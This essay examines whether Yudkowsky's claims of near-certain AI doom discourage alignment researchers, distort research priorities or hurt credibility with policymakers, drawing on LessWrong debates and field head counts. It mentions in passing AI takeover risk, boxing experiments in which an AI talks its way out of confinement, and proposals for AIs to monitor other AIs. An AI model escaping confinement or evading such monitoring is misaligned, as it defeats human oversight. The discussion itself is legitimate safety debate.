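Greenberg responds to hopelessness by saying that certainty of doom is overconfident and that anyone less certain has something to act on. Rodriguez copes by thinking about the worlds in which the problem exists and people can solve it, because her work could help only in those. Neither says that the odds have to be good. Greenberg's advice, as Rodriguez summarizes it, is that people facing extinction could act like a patient with a probably terminal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Yudkowsky's 2022 post recommends nearly the same attitude, and it made at least one reader cry.

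A member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate protest group, told LessWrong readers something similar. Activists there had become too depressed to act, some of them suicidal, and the group came to see this as a primary threat to its work. It now has entire teams and trainings devoted to the problem, and asks members which activities they could keep up for another decade. The activist said the effort was working, and that optimism was neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that gets people to act.

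## Whether it drives researchers away or silences them

People can be anxious about AI and still work on it every day, as many respondents to the mental health survey evidently did. Critics say the message of near-certain doom also deprives the field of researchers. Some people who hear it may never take up alignment, and some who already work on alignment may quit. Others may stay but stop proposing ideas or disagreeing in public. A head count would show whether large numbers of people were leaving or staying away, but it would miss those who stayed and went quiet.

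### A private list of disagreements

In June 2022, two months after "death with dignity", Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks people will have to build advanced AI safely on the first critical try, without the simple, robust methods that a hundred years of work would have given them. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible for human science to solve in that much time.

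Christiano soon wrote a reply setting out where he agreed and disagreed. In the comments, a researcher said he had written his own list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out but kept it private. He had reached about ten of the same conclusions as Christiano. For example, both thought that people could learn a lot from trial and error before the first critical try, and that Yudkowsky slides from "this approach doesn't obviously solve alignment" to "this approach is doomed". The researcher also had a few points that Christiano had not made. He disagreed with both men in thinking that companies may have to solve some alignment problems just to sell their products, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

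Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid of how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought something similar had happened on his own side, where the conversation's tone shifted quickly once he "was first to say everybody's dead". He said that people who thought they had solutions should talk.

Several readers told him that he was a large part of the problem. One said that people stop proposing plans when a very well-respected figure writes a long, angry post about how nobody else can do original work. Most of them, the reader said, conclude that "they should just shut up because they're not you", even if they seem to have a solution.

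Yudkowsky said he was worried that the researcher had expected hostility from other people too. A layperson who wanted to follow the field replied, "Respectfully, no shit Sherlock," and said this is what happens when a community leader makes a norm of condescending to people who ask questions. The layperson said they would never post questions or criticisms on LessWrong, because if Yudkowsky didn't put them down, somebody who had learned from his example would. They thought the site had become noticeably more hostile since "death with dignity", and that Yudkowsky was at least partly to blame.

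The researcher then answered the question himself, trying to give his true reasons and not the ones that would make him look good. He ranked them:

1. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort, and he had decided it wasn't worth it.
2. He had no name recognition and feared that readers would take him for a self-impressed newcomer. He was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, so he was especially protective of his reputation.
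3. He expected somebody more established to write a better rebuttal, and somebody did.
4. He felt a general anxiety about posting his thoughts.
5. He considered *AGI Ruin* unhelpful or worse, was "pretty mad about it", and worried that he would sound angrier than he wanted to.
6. He was due to teach a course on MIRI-style decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He put this at perhaps 1% of his hesitation.

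None of these reasons is that a rebuttal would be pointless because humanity is finished. The researcher had never accepted the forecast and was joining the field at the time, so the forecast could hardly have made him give up. His main reason would keep most people from writing most things. Yudkowsky's manner could well have strengthened the second and fourth reasons, but junior people in many fields have both.

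This is only one person's account, but he was reporting his own motives, while the critics in the thread were mostly guessing at other people's. There is a little more evidence that such reluctance was common. One commenter pointed out that Aryeh Englander had begun his questions about AI risk by admitting that he was reluctant to ask them.

### Forecast and scorn

The people most likely to have a list of disagreements they haven't voiced are those who don't believe the forecast. If the forecast silences them, it must do so socially, by making disagreement feel foolish or risky. A famous person's great confidence might do that, but most of the complaints in the thread were about contempt.

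One of Yudkowsky's critics objected to saying that idiots are drowning the field in low-quality ideas. People who might have something to contribute can't tell whether they are among those idiots, so some of them keep quiet. The critic did not object to anger, or to telling some people "dude, we're going to die", and thought it a bad idea to pretend that things are better than they are.

This complaint predates the 2022 posts. In a comment on the November 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one reader wrote that some of the brightest and earliest thinkers on alignment had pursued whatever fascinated them, realised they were getting nowhere, and decided to "call everyone else fakers". The commenter later added that these were impressions and frustrations. Yudkowsky was already extremely gloomy in that discussion, so the earlier date doesn't show whether the complaint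 was a response to scorn or to pessimism.

TurnTrout, another prominent LessWrong user, suggested a way for readers to protect themselves. He treats Yudkowsky as a source of claims that are often interesting and sometimes true. "If Eliezer says we are doomed, that's another claim to be evaluated," he wrote, and he does the same when Yudkowsky says that everyone's ideas are awful. When he notices himself calculating status, he tries to ignore it, because he sees the point as finding a technical solution, not earning Yudkowsky's respect.

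This is good advice for a reader, but it does little for the field. Someone objected that people do care about status, and that anyone who wants to win has to plan for people as they are. The objector said that on LessWrong, people who disagreed with Yudkowsky needed a much better argument to get a hearing than people who agreed with him. TurnTrout mostly accepted this. He had meant to offer readers a way to think for themselves, and he agreed that the incentives were bad. He blamed Yudkowsky's condescension and rudeness, along with other failures, such as users ganging up to show that Yudkowsky had to be right.

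Some readers did not want Yudkowsky to be gentler. One would have liked him to be the first to evaluate their plan, because he was so obviously not trying to look professional or impressive that his verdict would be easier to trust. Another told him that *AGI Ruin* had made alignment look easier. This reader had expected a gloomy post and was relieved to find no new kind of obstacle in it.

Fewer proposals would be an improvement if most of them fail to get past a fundamental barrier. In another discussion, a commenter argued that newcomers often hear "there is nothing you can do" when someone is really telling them that their first idea runs into such a barrier. The newcomers then suggest a series of patches that don't get past it, the commenter said, when they would do better to stop and study the problem.

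Scorn discourages unconfident people at least as much as it discourages poor work. It may have helped keep the graduate student quiet, although he had independently reached many of Christiano's conclusions. By the student's account, LessWrong was still getting a fair number of "ramblings by someone with a shallow understanding of alignment", so the people who most needed discouraging apparently kept posting.

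A forecast of near-certain doom can't be fully separated from scorn for other researchers. Someone who puts doom at 95% has to believe that everything people are doing or will do to prevent it, taken together, has at most a 5% chance of working. That is a low opinion of their colleagues' prospects, however politely they express it. But they can hold it without calling their colleagues fakers, and someone with a more moderate forecast who did call them fakers would probably silence people too.

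### People who lost motivation or left

Jeffrey Ladish gave some evidence that the forecast itself can hurt an established researcher. A few days after the April 2022 post, he published *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He thinks Yudkowsky recommends the right strategy but gives it a terrible name, one that makes him picture a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still save the game, and plays as if one of them will turn up.

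In the comments, Ladish said he worried that Yudkowsky's framing would discourage people from trying to come up with good plans. The day before, he had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who said "their motivation had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky constantly saying that all their plans would fail. Ladish was pretty sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

The report is second-hand and anonymous, and losing some motivation isn't the same as leaving, but it fits the critics' account better than anything in the June thread. A leading researcher has less reason than a graduate student to fear looking stupid, and "all your plans will fail" is close to what near-certain doom implies about any one person's work. Yudkowsky's tone or repetition may also have contributed. Ladish himself said he didn't currently know of any outs but was working on things an out might require, so his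 own very bleak view apparently didn't stop him from working.

A LessWrong commenter mentions that a friend of someone called Elizabeth left AI safety for other worthwhile work, on the grounds that nobody could do anything about the problem. The commenter approves, arguing that if the most pessimistic people are right, humans can't do much about extinction and leaving is the rational response.

The story is third-hand, and the commenter doesn't say what probability the friend gave, or whether the friend got the idea from Yudkowsky, from somebody else or from working on the problem. If the story is accurate, believing that nothing can be done ended one person's career in AI safety. Critics who blame the pessimists' public statements would also have to show that those statements led to the belief.

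Other people give up for more ordinary reasons. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes rejection emails from AI safety organisations that report 400 to 700 applications for each job, which means at best a 0.25% chance of getting it. Prometheus finds it hard to justify continuing, since "it's super important" is a poor argument when other talented people would do the job anyway. This is also a feeling that one's efforts make no difference, but it comes from competition. Under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a commenter asked someone who had stopped trying to become a safety researcher whether the obstacles had been technical, and mentioned funding running out.

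Two well-publicised resignations in 2026 do not support the critics' claim that declaring doom near-certain drives researchers away. In one, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Gizmodo. He wanted work that let him keep his integrity, and did not say that safety research was futile.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was plainly frightened. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that those who build the technology "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, his announcement had more than 700,000 likes and 140 million views. Pessimists would like many more people to leave the companies building AI, as he did, but a moderate who thinks careful people inside those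 companies make AI safer might count him as a loss.

### People who joined

Like the reader already mentioned, a second reader said the "death with dignity" post had persuaded them to start working on alignment. They hoped that enough new people would find angles others had missed, and added that Yudkowsky "is not a god" and that everybody should try their best.

People who say in a comment thread that they intend to work on alignment don't necessarily become researchers. One planned to spend four days that month thinking about alignment, and expected it to remain a hobby because Europe had no organisations of the kind they would need. Someone encouraged them and suggested other ways to help, such as facilitating an online course or hosting dinners for a few interested people.

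In a more recent comment, someone describes reading *AGI Ruin* at 21 and spending nearly a year burned out, weeping at night while imagining superintelligences tearing away everyone they loved. The commenter is now 24, works on AI safety research and finds it deeply rewarding. Both sides could cite this case. But the commenter doesn't say the essay was the reason for joining, and a calmer introduction might have brought them into the field without the year of misery.

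People who were put off are much harder to find. A talented student who reads *AGI Ruin*, decides the problem is hopeless and becomes a cardiologist has little reason to say so on LessWrong. Others never look into the problem because they distrust Yudkowsky or his community, not because they think it is hopeless.

According to the graduate student, Yudkowsky also thinks people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they noticed the problem by themselves. The student called this insane and pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently. Almost everyone who joins alignment research now heard about the problem from somebody else, so believing Yudkowsky on this would give them a good reason to stay away, even if they thought humanity's chances were excellent.

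On the other side, one commenter thought that if Yudkowsky had never existed, far fewer people would be convinced there was a problem at all. That seems likely, but his influence comes from all his years of argument, most of them before the post. The comment therefore doesn't show that declaring doom near-certain brought in more people than a less confident warning would have.

### The size of the field

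If declaring doom near-certain were driving researchers away, head counts of the field should show it. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in about September 2022, put the number at about 300 in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as governance. People were still citing the figure of 300 in 2023, when they compared it with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. McAleese repeated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). All his figures are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

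| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical AI safety | about 100 | about 500 |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 |

McAleese's method is rough. He lists every organisation he can find and makes what he calls an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and research. Readers of the first count disputed his figures for individual institutes, where many of the listed fellows mainly worked elsewhere. Readers of the second thought his numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked low, and one suggested that he might be undercounting the whole field by 50% to 100%. Some of the apparent growth comes from better searching, since the 2025 list includes organisations the earlier one missed.

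Better searching can't explain all of the increase. The organisations on the 2025 list that were founded in 2023 or later have about 240 technical staff between them. Some of those people will have moved from older groups, but that is still a lot of jobs at organisations that did not exist when Yudkowsky published "death with dignity". On a cruder measure that doesn't depend on the list, McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025.

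His 2022 model, which extended the earlier trend, implied 484 technical staff in 2025. He counted 604, about 25% more, though the more complete list probably accounts for part of the difference. If pessimism had caused a large net loss of researchers, the count should have been below the trend.

Plenty of people also still want to join. By one estimate from spring 2026, the field's research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people this year, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Applications are a poor measure of devotion, since an AI startup that Prometheus once ran got more than 300 applicants for each job without advertising. Still, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that newcomers think the cause is lost.

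MIRI, the institute most closely associated with near-certain doom, is one notable example in McAleese's data of an organisation leaving technical alignment. He lists its technical research, with ten staff, as ending in 2024, and lists MIRI again from that year as an advocacy organisation with five. MIRI went into politics instead of giving up, though anyone who thinks technical research could succeed may still regret losing those ten people.

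So there was no general exodus. A smaller loss is quite possible, because other changes between 2022 and 2025 could have hidden it. AI became far more capable and famous, funding grew, and many people other than Yudkowsky and Soares were warning of the danger, most of them less certain of doom. Governments also hired researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, accounts for about 75 of the people on McAleese's two lists, and the European AI Office for another 50. The counts would be the same whether the pessimists had scared off 100 technical researchers, so that the field reached 600 instead of 700, or had recruited 100 people who would otherwise have done something else.

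In McAleese's model, the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year, while one reader calculated from other data that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40%. If that is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on AI. Public claims that doom is near-certain could be one reason, but the companies building AI also have far more money for hiring.

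The head count also gives junior and senior researchers equal weight. The fellowships produce mostly junior researchers, and by 2026 the field had too few senior people to supervise them. A young field growing this fast would be short of experienced staff even without any talk of doom, but the shortage makes each senior researcher harder to replace. If the one Ladish spoke to had quit, McAleese's total would have fallen by only one, but a few more fellowship places would not have made up for the loss.

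## Whether it makes useful work look pointless

Someone can give up on alignment because they have decided it isn't worth their time, even if they aren't miserable or afraid of looking stupid. In the comments on "death with dignity", Richard Kennaway said he would work on the problem if he had any ideas that might survive Yudkowsky's criticism. He had none, so he tended to his own affairs instead. Another commenter suggested an introductory course or some careers advice. Kennaway declined because he had no ideas in the field and shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about much of its current work. The other commenter then suggested recruiting or donating, but said they would understand if Kennaway thought the odds were too low to bother.

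Kennaway's doubts were about the work itself. Low odds are a different reason for staying out, and a surprisingly poor one.

### What it is worth to double the odds

In his post, Yudkowsky measures progress in log odds. If p is humanity's chance of survival, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log odds are log2(p/(1−p)). Adding 1 to the log odds (one bit) doubles the odds, and Yudkowsky counts this as one point of dignity.

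If the chance of survival is 0.1%, doubling the odds from 1:999 to 2:999 raises it to just under 0.2%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it to 66.7%, a gain of about 16.7 points. The second gain is roughly 167 times as large, but each earns one dignity point.

Multiplying each increase in the chance of survival by the 8 billion people alive also gives the expected number of lives saved.

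| Chance of survival | Log odds | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 5% | −4.25 | 9.5% | 4.5 | 360 million |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 | 650 million |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |

Doubling humanity's odds of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would save about 8 million expected lives, roughly the population of New York City. A single researcher is unlikely to achieve that. But if one bit is a doubling of the odds, even a thousandth of a bit, starting from 0.1%, is worth about 5,500 expected lives, far more than most doctors save in a career.

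The middle rows matter more to this dispute because near-certainty starts at about 90%. A little progress is worth about half as much to someone who puts doom at 90% as to someone who puts it at 50%, and still more than a quarter as much at 95%. So most people who are nearly certain of doom still have substantial reason to work on the problem, though less than a moderate has.

Improving the odds of survival has little value only when those odds are very close to zero, and Yudkowsky wrote "0%". One reader had no idea whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Another wondered whether he meant one in a billion, which someone else in the thread thought would be a crazy number to believe. At one in a billion, doubling the odds would save eight lives in expectation, and a person might save more by becoming a doctor.

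### What the unit is for

Log odds make it possible to compare plans that all seem to leave the chance of survival near 0%. A plan that leaves humanity with a 0.2% chance and one that leaves it with 0.4% both sound hopeless, but the second is one bit better. One commenter thought people could judge whether a plan was sane and careful more reliably than a tiny change in the probability of death. They might see that one plan was worth four points of dignity and another only three, even if both looked certain to fail.

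The unit also helps people who disagree about doom to talk to each other. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked this part. He imagined a huge advance in understanding what an AI knows and how it thinks, which might lower his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first drop looks large and the second negligible, but each is about one bit. The two could therefore agree on how much the research had achieved even though they disagreed about how much remained to be done.

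Christiano also gave a simple model that would explain this. In it, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold, and the quality people eventually achieve follows a logistic distribution. Raising the average quality by one unit then adds the same number of bits to the log-odds of success wherever the threshold is.

Another commenter explained the idea without logarithms. A plane crashes in the ocean, and the survivors know the shore is to the west but not how far. An optimist expects to swim a few miles and a pessimist expects a thousand, but they can still agree on how far they have come and that they should swim west.

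How hard people should work may still depend on how likely they think success is. A swimmer who thinks land is just over the horizon should exhaust himself getting there, while one who thinks it is a thousand miles away might reasonably float for a while and talk to his friends. Counting in bits hides this difference, though Yudkowsky himself eased off once the chance of survival looked well below 50%.

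A commenter also found a case in which maximising log odds leads to a plainly bad choice. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave it with a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan gives a 0.55% chance on average, which is worth 4 million more expected lives. But its average log odds are −8.3, against −7.6 for the first plan, so someone maximising average dignity points would choose the first plan, even though it is more likely to kill everyone. They might even avoid finding out how bad things were, because learning the truth would lower their average score in the same way as the gamble.

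A reply compared the rule to a gambler's habit of never staking all his money, which makes sense if he expects more chances to bet. On this view, people should try to raise the log odds in the short term, while the chance of survival is very low, but their long-term goal is to raise the probability itself. That seems right, and it means dignity points can help someone choose between projects but are a bad guide to how much of their life to devote to them.

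### Convenient assumptions

If the probability is what counts, people may be tempted to concentrate on the worlds where their work would matter. In his post, Yudkowsky attacks a reckless version of this. He imagines a reader who has heard strong arguments that their clever scheme for saving the world won't work, but who proposes to act as if it will, because everyone dies anyway if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky's main objection to plans that rely on a specific lucky break is that, while something may turn out easier than expected, it probably won't be the particular thing a given plan needs. He expects any survivors to be people who kept facing their real situation and were ready to use whatever luck they got.

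He also says people keep making such assumptions. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it's false. In his view, an expected-utility argument could justify this at most once, and people who do it usually don't keep track of how many times they have done it.

Suppose a researcher assumes that powerful AI is 20 years away, that companies will share their safety methods, that an AI's reasoning will stay readable, and that governments will enforce the rules. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.16%, or about 1 in 600. The researcher's plan may be excellent if all four are true, but that is very unlikely.

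Moderates can agree with this. Christiano, in his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also warns against planning as if we live in an unlikely world where alignment is easy. He says that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people would probably have guessed wrong about how. He too recommends maximising log odds when things look doomed.

Yudkowsky's next step is less convincing. He expects alignment to be a field where almost everything goes wrong, like building rocket prototypes but worse. He thinks a plan that looks certain to work, even to him, might therefore have a 50% chance, and a plan that seems to have a 40% chance has none. Discounting heavily for optimism is sensible in a field like that, but a project only looks pointless if somebody rounds the remaining chance down to zero. A heavy discount could instead turn 40% into 4%, or 1%, and either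 would be a huge improvement for someone who starts at 0.1%.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish offers "playing to your outs" as a better name for Yudkowsky's strategy and tries to separate it from wishful thinking. He distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for people to survive. Any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, so he thinks it's legitimate to pick one and work on it even if the others look unlikely. For example, if every route to survival requires governments to enforce some rules, working on enforcement isn't wishful thinking.

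The most common objection was that a card player can know their outs, the cards that would save the game, while nobody knows everything that might save humanity. One commenter told readers to imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" at them until they felt it in their bones. People who play only to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they never noticed. Another commenter pointed out that one out may be the next few turns going better than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats staking everything on one card. A third preferred the approach of a programmer who can't find the bugs in some software and tidies the code instead.

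Critics also feared that "play to your outs" would invite reckless plans, since a player with one card left has no reason to hold back. One argued that a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but might not be if it improved them by 0.02%. People following the slogan would take either action if nothing better were available. Like counting in dignity points, it helps them pick the best option but not judge whether that option is good enough. Another critic pictured 100 people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

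Ladish thought the worry about dangerous plans was legitimate, but he thought it was a bigger problem that people weren't trying to come up with good ones. One commenter wanted to use both slogans. In the commenter's view, readers could take "death with dignity" to heart once, as a reason not to deceive themselves, and many of them would then do better daily work by thinking about their outs.

### Measures that help a little

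Moderates often complain that near-certainty makes people undervalue work that would only help somewhat. Christiano agrees that the first critical try, when failure would be fatal, has to succeed, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier failures. Researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to study, along with theoretical questions they can't yet answer. But Christiano thinks nothing forces companies to solve these problems, because they can build valuable products without doing so. He thinks this makes alignment vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

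They also disagree about interpretability research, which in Yudkowsky's post leads only to a warning that is ignored. Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about the field and mostly ignorant of its current state. He argues that showing one way of using the tools would fail doesn't make the research hopeless, because future researchers can choose another. But Christiano also thinks interpretability is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. He says he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made his claims with moderate confidence, so he is objecting partly to Yudkowsky's certainty.

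Some of this may come from a habit of mind that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, describes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She guesses that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. If there is some economic pressure to build dangerous AI, they assume nothing can resist it. If a regulation won't stop every dangerous project, they consider it worthless, and if a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay at all. Grace thinks this is a bad habit because real pressures are usually finite. She calls her diagnosis a weak guess and says it is very possibly unfair.

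It does seem to fit Yudkowsky's prediction that Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later if its rivals backed off. He grants the delay a little extra dignity, but another year for 8 billion people adds up to 100 million lives of 80 years. By that measure, a delay could be worth more than doubling the odds of survival from 0.1%, and it could be worth having even if everyone were certain to die at the end of it.

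Grace also gives examples of people holding back valuable technologies or being slow to develop them. She writes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that a large economic incentive doesn't always lead people to develop a technology quickly, but they don't show that companies would slow down AI, where there is far more money and rivalry.

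Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied to Yudkowsky more directly in 2023. In *Success without dignity*, he imagines that the groups working on existential risk from AI hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. Even then, he gives humanity a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, partly because, with luck, AI systems that are only about as capable as people may turn out to be fairly easy to align.

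Karnofsky argues that companies could then try fairly ordinary precautions, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others and testing their systems against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They might do this partly for commercial reasons, for example to avoid lawsuits. If these methods kept working for long enough, large numbers of reasonably safe AIs could help find a better solution to alignment, or produce a demonstration of danger clear enough to persuade governments to act.

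He expects most of this to go badly by any normal standard, with rules that companies can game and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. He compares it to a bednet with gaping holes, which may still protect the person sleeping under it from malaria.

Karnofsky contrasts two attitudes to the work. The first is that humanity is doomed without a miracle, so almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting unexpectedly brilliant people. The second, which he holds, is that every little bit helps, including security research, monitoring, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. The first attitude still leaves people with plenty to do, but it makes much ordinary work look like a waste of time.

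*Success without dignity* admits that many readers will find its picture vague and wishful, and that they may be right. One commenter doubted that society muddles through as well as the post suggests. The commenter argued that social media companies made few efforts to prevent their products from changing society for the worse, and that the food industry did no better with obesity. In the commenter's view, new technology keeps creating problems, and people don't seem to be getting better at fixing them.

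Karnofsky's 10% is also lower than his tone suggests. His estimate is for a world in which people make little extra effort, but someone who put the chance of doom at 89% even in that world could agree with it. That person would be very close to believing doom is near-certain and could still believe that every little bit helps. Small efforts look worthless to someone who believes that humanity is stuck at the very bottom of the curve and that no realistic improvement would move it off.

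### The charge of false comfort

The pessimists answer that some work doesn't help at all. Yudkowsky defends MIRI's failed attempt at alignment by asking whether it should instead have worked on "easy irrelevant fake problems" and had an illusion of progress while nobody tried the hard ones. He thinks hopeless schemes take resources from efforts that might leave humanity better prepared to benefit from a stroke of luck.

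If ten good researchers spend five years on a method that can't work, the world loses whatever else they would have done. A weak safety test could also make people less safe, because a company that mistakes it for proof of safety might release a system it would otherwise have held back.

But people can make this charge without being nearly certain of doom. Christiano, a moderate, agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever research is most tractable. A project can also be useful even if its chance of success is low. A commenter who was wary of just growing the field wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a lot if it succeeded. Whether a project would help a lot if it succeeded is a good test, and people can apply it without first settling on a P(doom).

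Conversely, Karnofsky wonders whether the belief that only a miracle can save humanity is convenient for people who would much rather pursue revolutionary ideas than deal with public relations. Each side suspects the other of choosing the work it enjoys, and both could be right about some people.

A bare forecast is a poor way to argue that research gives false comfort. Someone who says doom is 95% likely may have studied a dozen projects and found a different fault in each, but a listener who hears only the number can't tell which projects are bad, or whether one was merely underfunded. Kennaway picked up a general pessimism about "much of what is done" from Yudkowsky's published conversations, which at least give reasons that the forecast alone leaves out.

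### Slowing AI down, and breeding smarter researchers

Pessimists and their critics have both changed their views of attempts to slow AI development. In April 2022, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that government policy, if people tried it seriously, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding where alignment research would fail. Others were scornful. One said that the US government had imposed a moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, but that officials then decided a leading researcher's work didn't count and kept funding it. Another suggested that the optimists first try the easier task of getting that research banned.

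Yudkowsky wrote in his post that getting people to listen wasn't the main problem. In his reply two months later, Christiano also called preventing powerful AI a difficult policy problem, of a kind countries had often failed to solve even when the stakes were clearer. In her essay that December, Grace wrote that people around her had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI without much thought. She found this odd, since the same people had responded enthusiastically to the enormous difficulties of technical alignment.

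ChatGPT had come out a few weeks earlier. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that this and other developments had improved the discussion of extinction risk and provided "a glimmer of hope". Meaningful government regulation now seemed more likely, and MIRI had made policy the first of its three objectives in 2023. According to *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, slowing AI has also become a far more popular position in the community since Grace's essay.

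The pessimists deserve some credit for changing their plans when the facts changed, and Yudkowsky's post had told readers to be ready for surprises. But his forecast covered politics as well as technology, and the political part began to look doubtful within a year. Someone who took the forecast literally in April 2022 would have had little reason to start drafting regulations, though the drafts would soon have been useful.

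In other cases, the length of time left matters more than the odds. Another commenter on the 2022 post asked why nobody was putting serious money into cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses who could work on AI safety. The commenter thought this might add a few percentage points to the chance of survival. "Sure, why not," one person replied. "Sounds dignified to me." Someone else saw no realistic way for the children to grow up and contribute in time.

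People still raise that objection. An August 2026 FAQ that links to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is titled "Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and reprogenetics is the use of genetic technology in human reproduction.) The expected date of doom matters more here than its probability. Someone who gives doom a 30% chance but expects it within six years would have to drop reprogenetics, because the oldest children would still be in primary school, while someone who is 99% sure of doom, but not before 2070, could sensibly fund it.

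## How stated certainty affects credibility with policymakers and the public

The pessimists now mostly want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so they need to convince people who will never work on alignment. Critics say that claiming near-certainty makes this harder. A politician who hears that AI will almost certainly kill everyone may find the claim too implausible to look into. Another may hear the argument out but conclude that the speaker has poor judgement, because nobody could be so sure about something that has never happened. People who believe the warning at first may stop believing it, and ignore later ones, if years pass without a catastrophe.

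### The dispute over Yudkowsky's public relations

The comments on "death with dignity" include a long argument about whether Yudkowsky is bad at public relations. One commenter wrote that a brother they greatly respected had decided not to worry about AI. The brother saw Yudkowsky as a respected "alarmist" whose community looked like a cult, and concluded that its arguments weren't worth his time. The commenter couldn't blame him, saying that most people have never examined Scientology's doctrines closely either and aren't at fault for that.

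The brother dismissed the claim unread, but his main examples had little to do with how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was. One was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky made it famous by banning discussion of it on LessWrong. The other was Yudkowsky's refusal to publish the transcripts of experiments in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. The same commenter knew of somebody with enormous cultural influence who lost interest after a Google researcher linked the rationalist movement to the alt-right. Yudkowsky might still have lost both people if he had put the probability of doom at 30%.

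Another reader did blame the post, writing that their ability to take alignment seriously "was already hanging by a thread" and that they now saw a "doomist cult" going off the rails. But this reader also thought a rogue AI could do no more damage than an intelligent Russian with an internet connection, so a calmer post might not have won them over. Someone replied that doomsday groups do have a terrible record, and that the useful question is how much evidence it would take to believe a group that looks like one. It's a good question, but few people have time to answer it for every such group they come across.

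Readers who already trusted Yudkowsky reacted differently. One said they would also consider this the most likely future if he and MIRI did, because his reasoning had always seemed so good.

Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to the people he had alerted to the problem, and said his supporters like him enough to fund his institute and others he inspired. One defender thought the people who dislike him are mostly those he is telling to change course. His critic worried more about intelligent, powerful people who dislike him, since even a small hostile group could do great harm. Another person called him extremely skilled at capturing attention and terrible at getting people to do what he wants. These judgements are compatible, because a speaker could win over thousands of programmers and still fail to persuade a parliamentary committee.

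Yudkowsky accepts in his post that credibility matters. He advises against wailing in the streets because associating the belief with people who "act like idiots" would leave humanity in a worse position if an unexpected hope appeared. But this advice is about manner, and a stranger may find "survival is unattainable" just as wild when somebody says it calmly.

### If AGI arrives and everyone is still alive

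Another commenter on the post imagined how the pessimists might end up looking foolish. In this scenario, the first AGI, or something close to it, arrives before any AI that could kill everyone. Technologists point out that AGI came, everybody is fine, and Yudkowsky is "still reciting his doomer nonsense". He protests that he never said it would kill everyone right away, but they repost old remarks that sound as if he did. He and MIRI, and probably rationalists in general, become a laughing stock. The commenter thought people could still do useful alignment work during this period, so the pessimists would lose the public's trust while they still needed it.

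It would be unfair to mock the pessimists because people have survived so far. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, ten years of cars crossing safely don't show that she was wrong. The pessimists' forecast is about superintelligence, which nobody has built, and both they and their opponents expected people to survive until somebody builds it, so survival to date doesn't favour either side.

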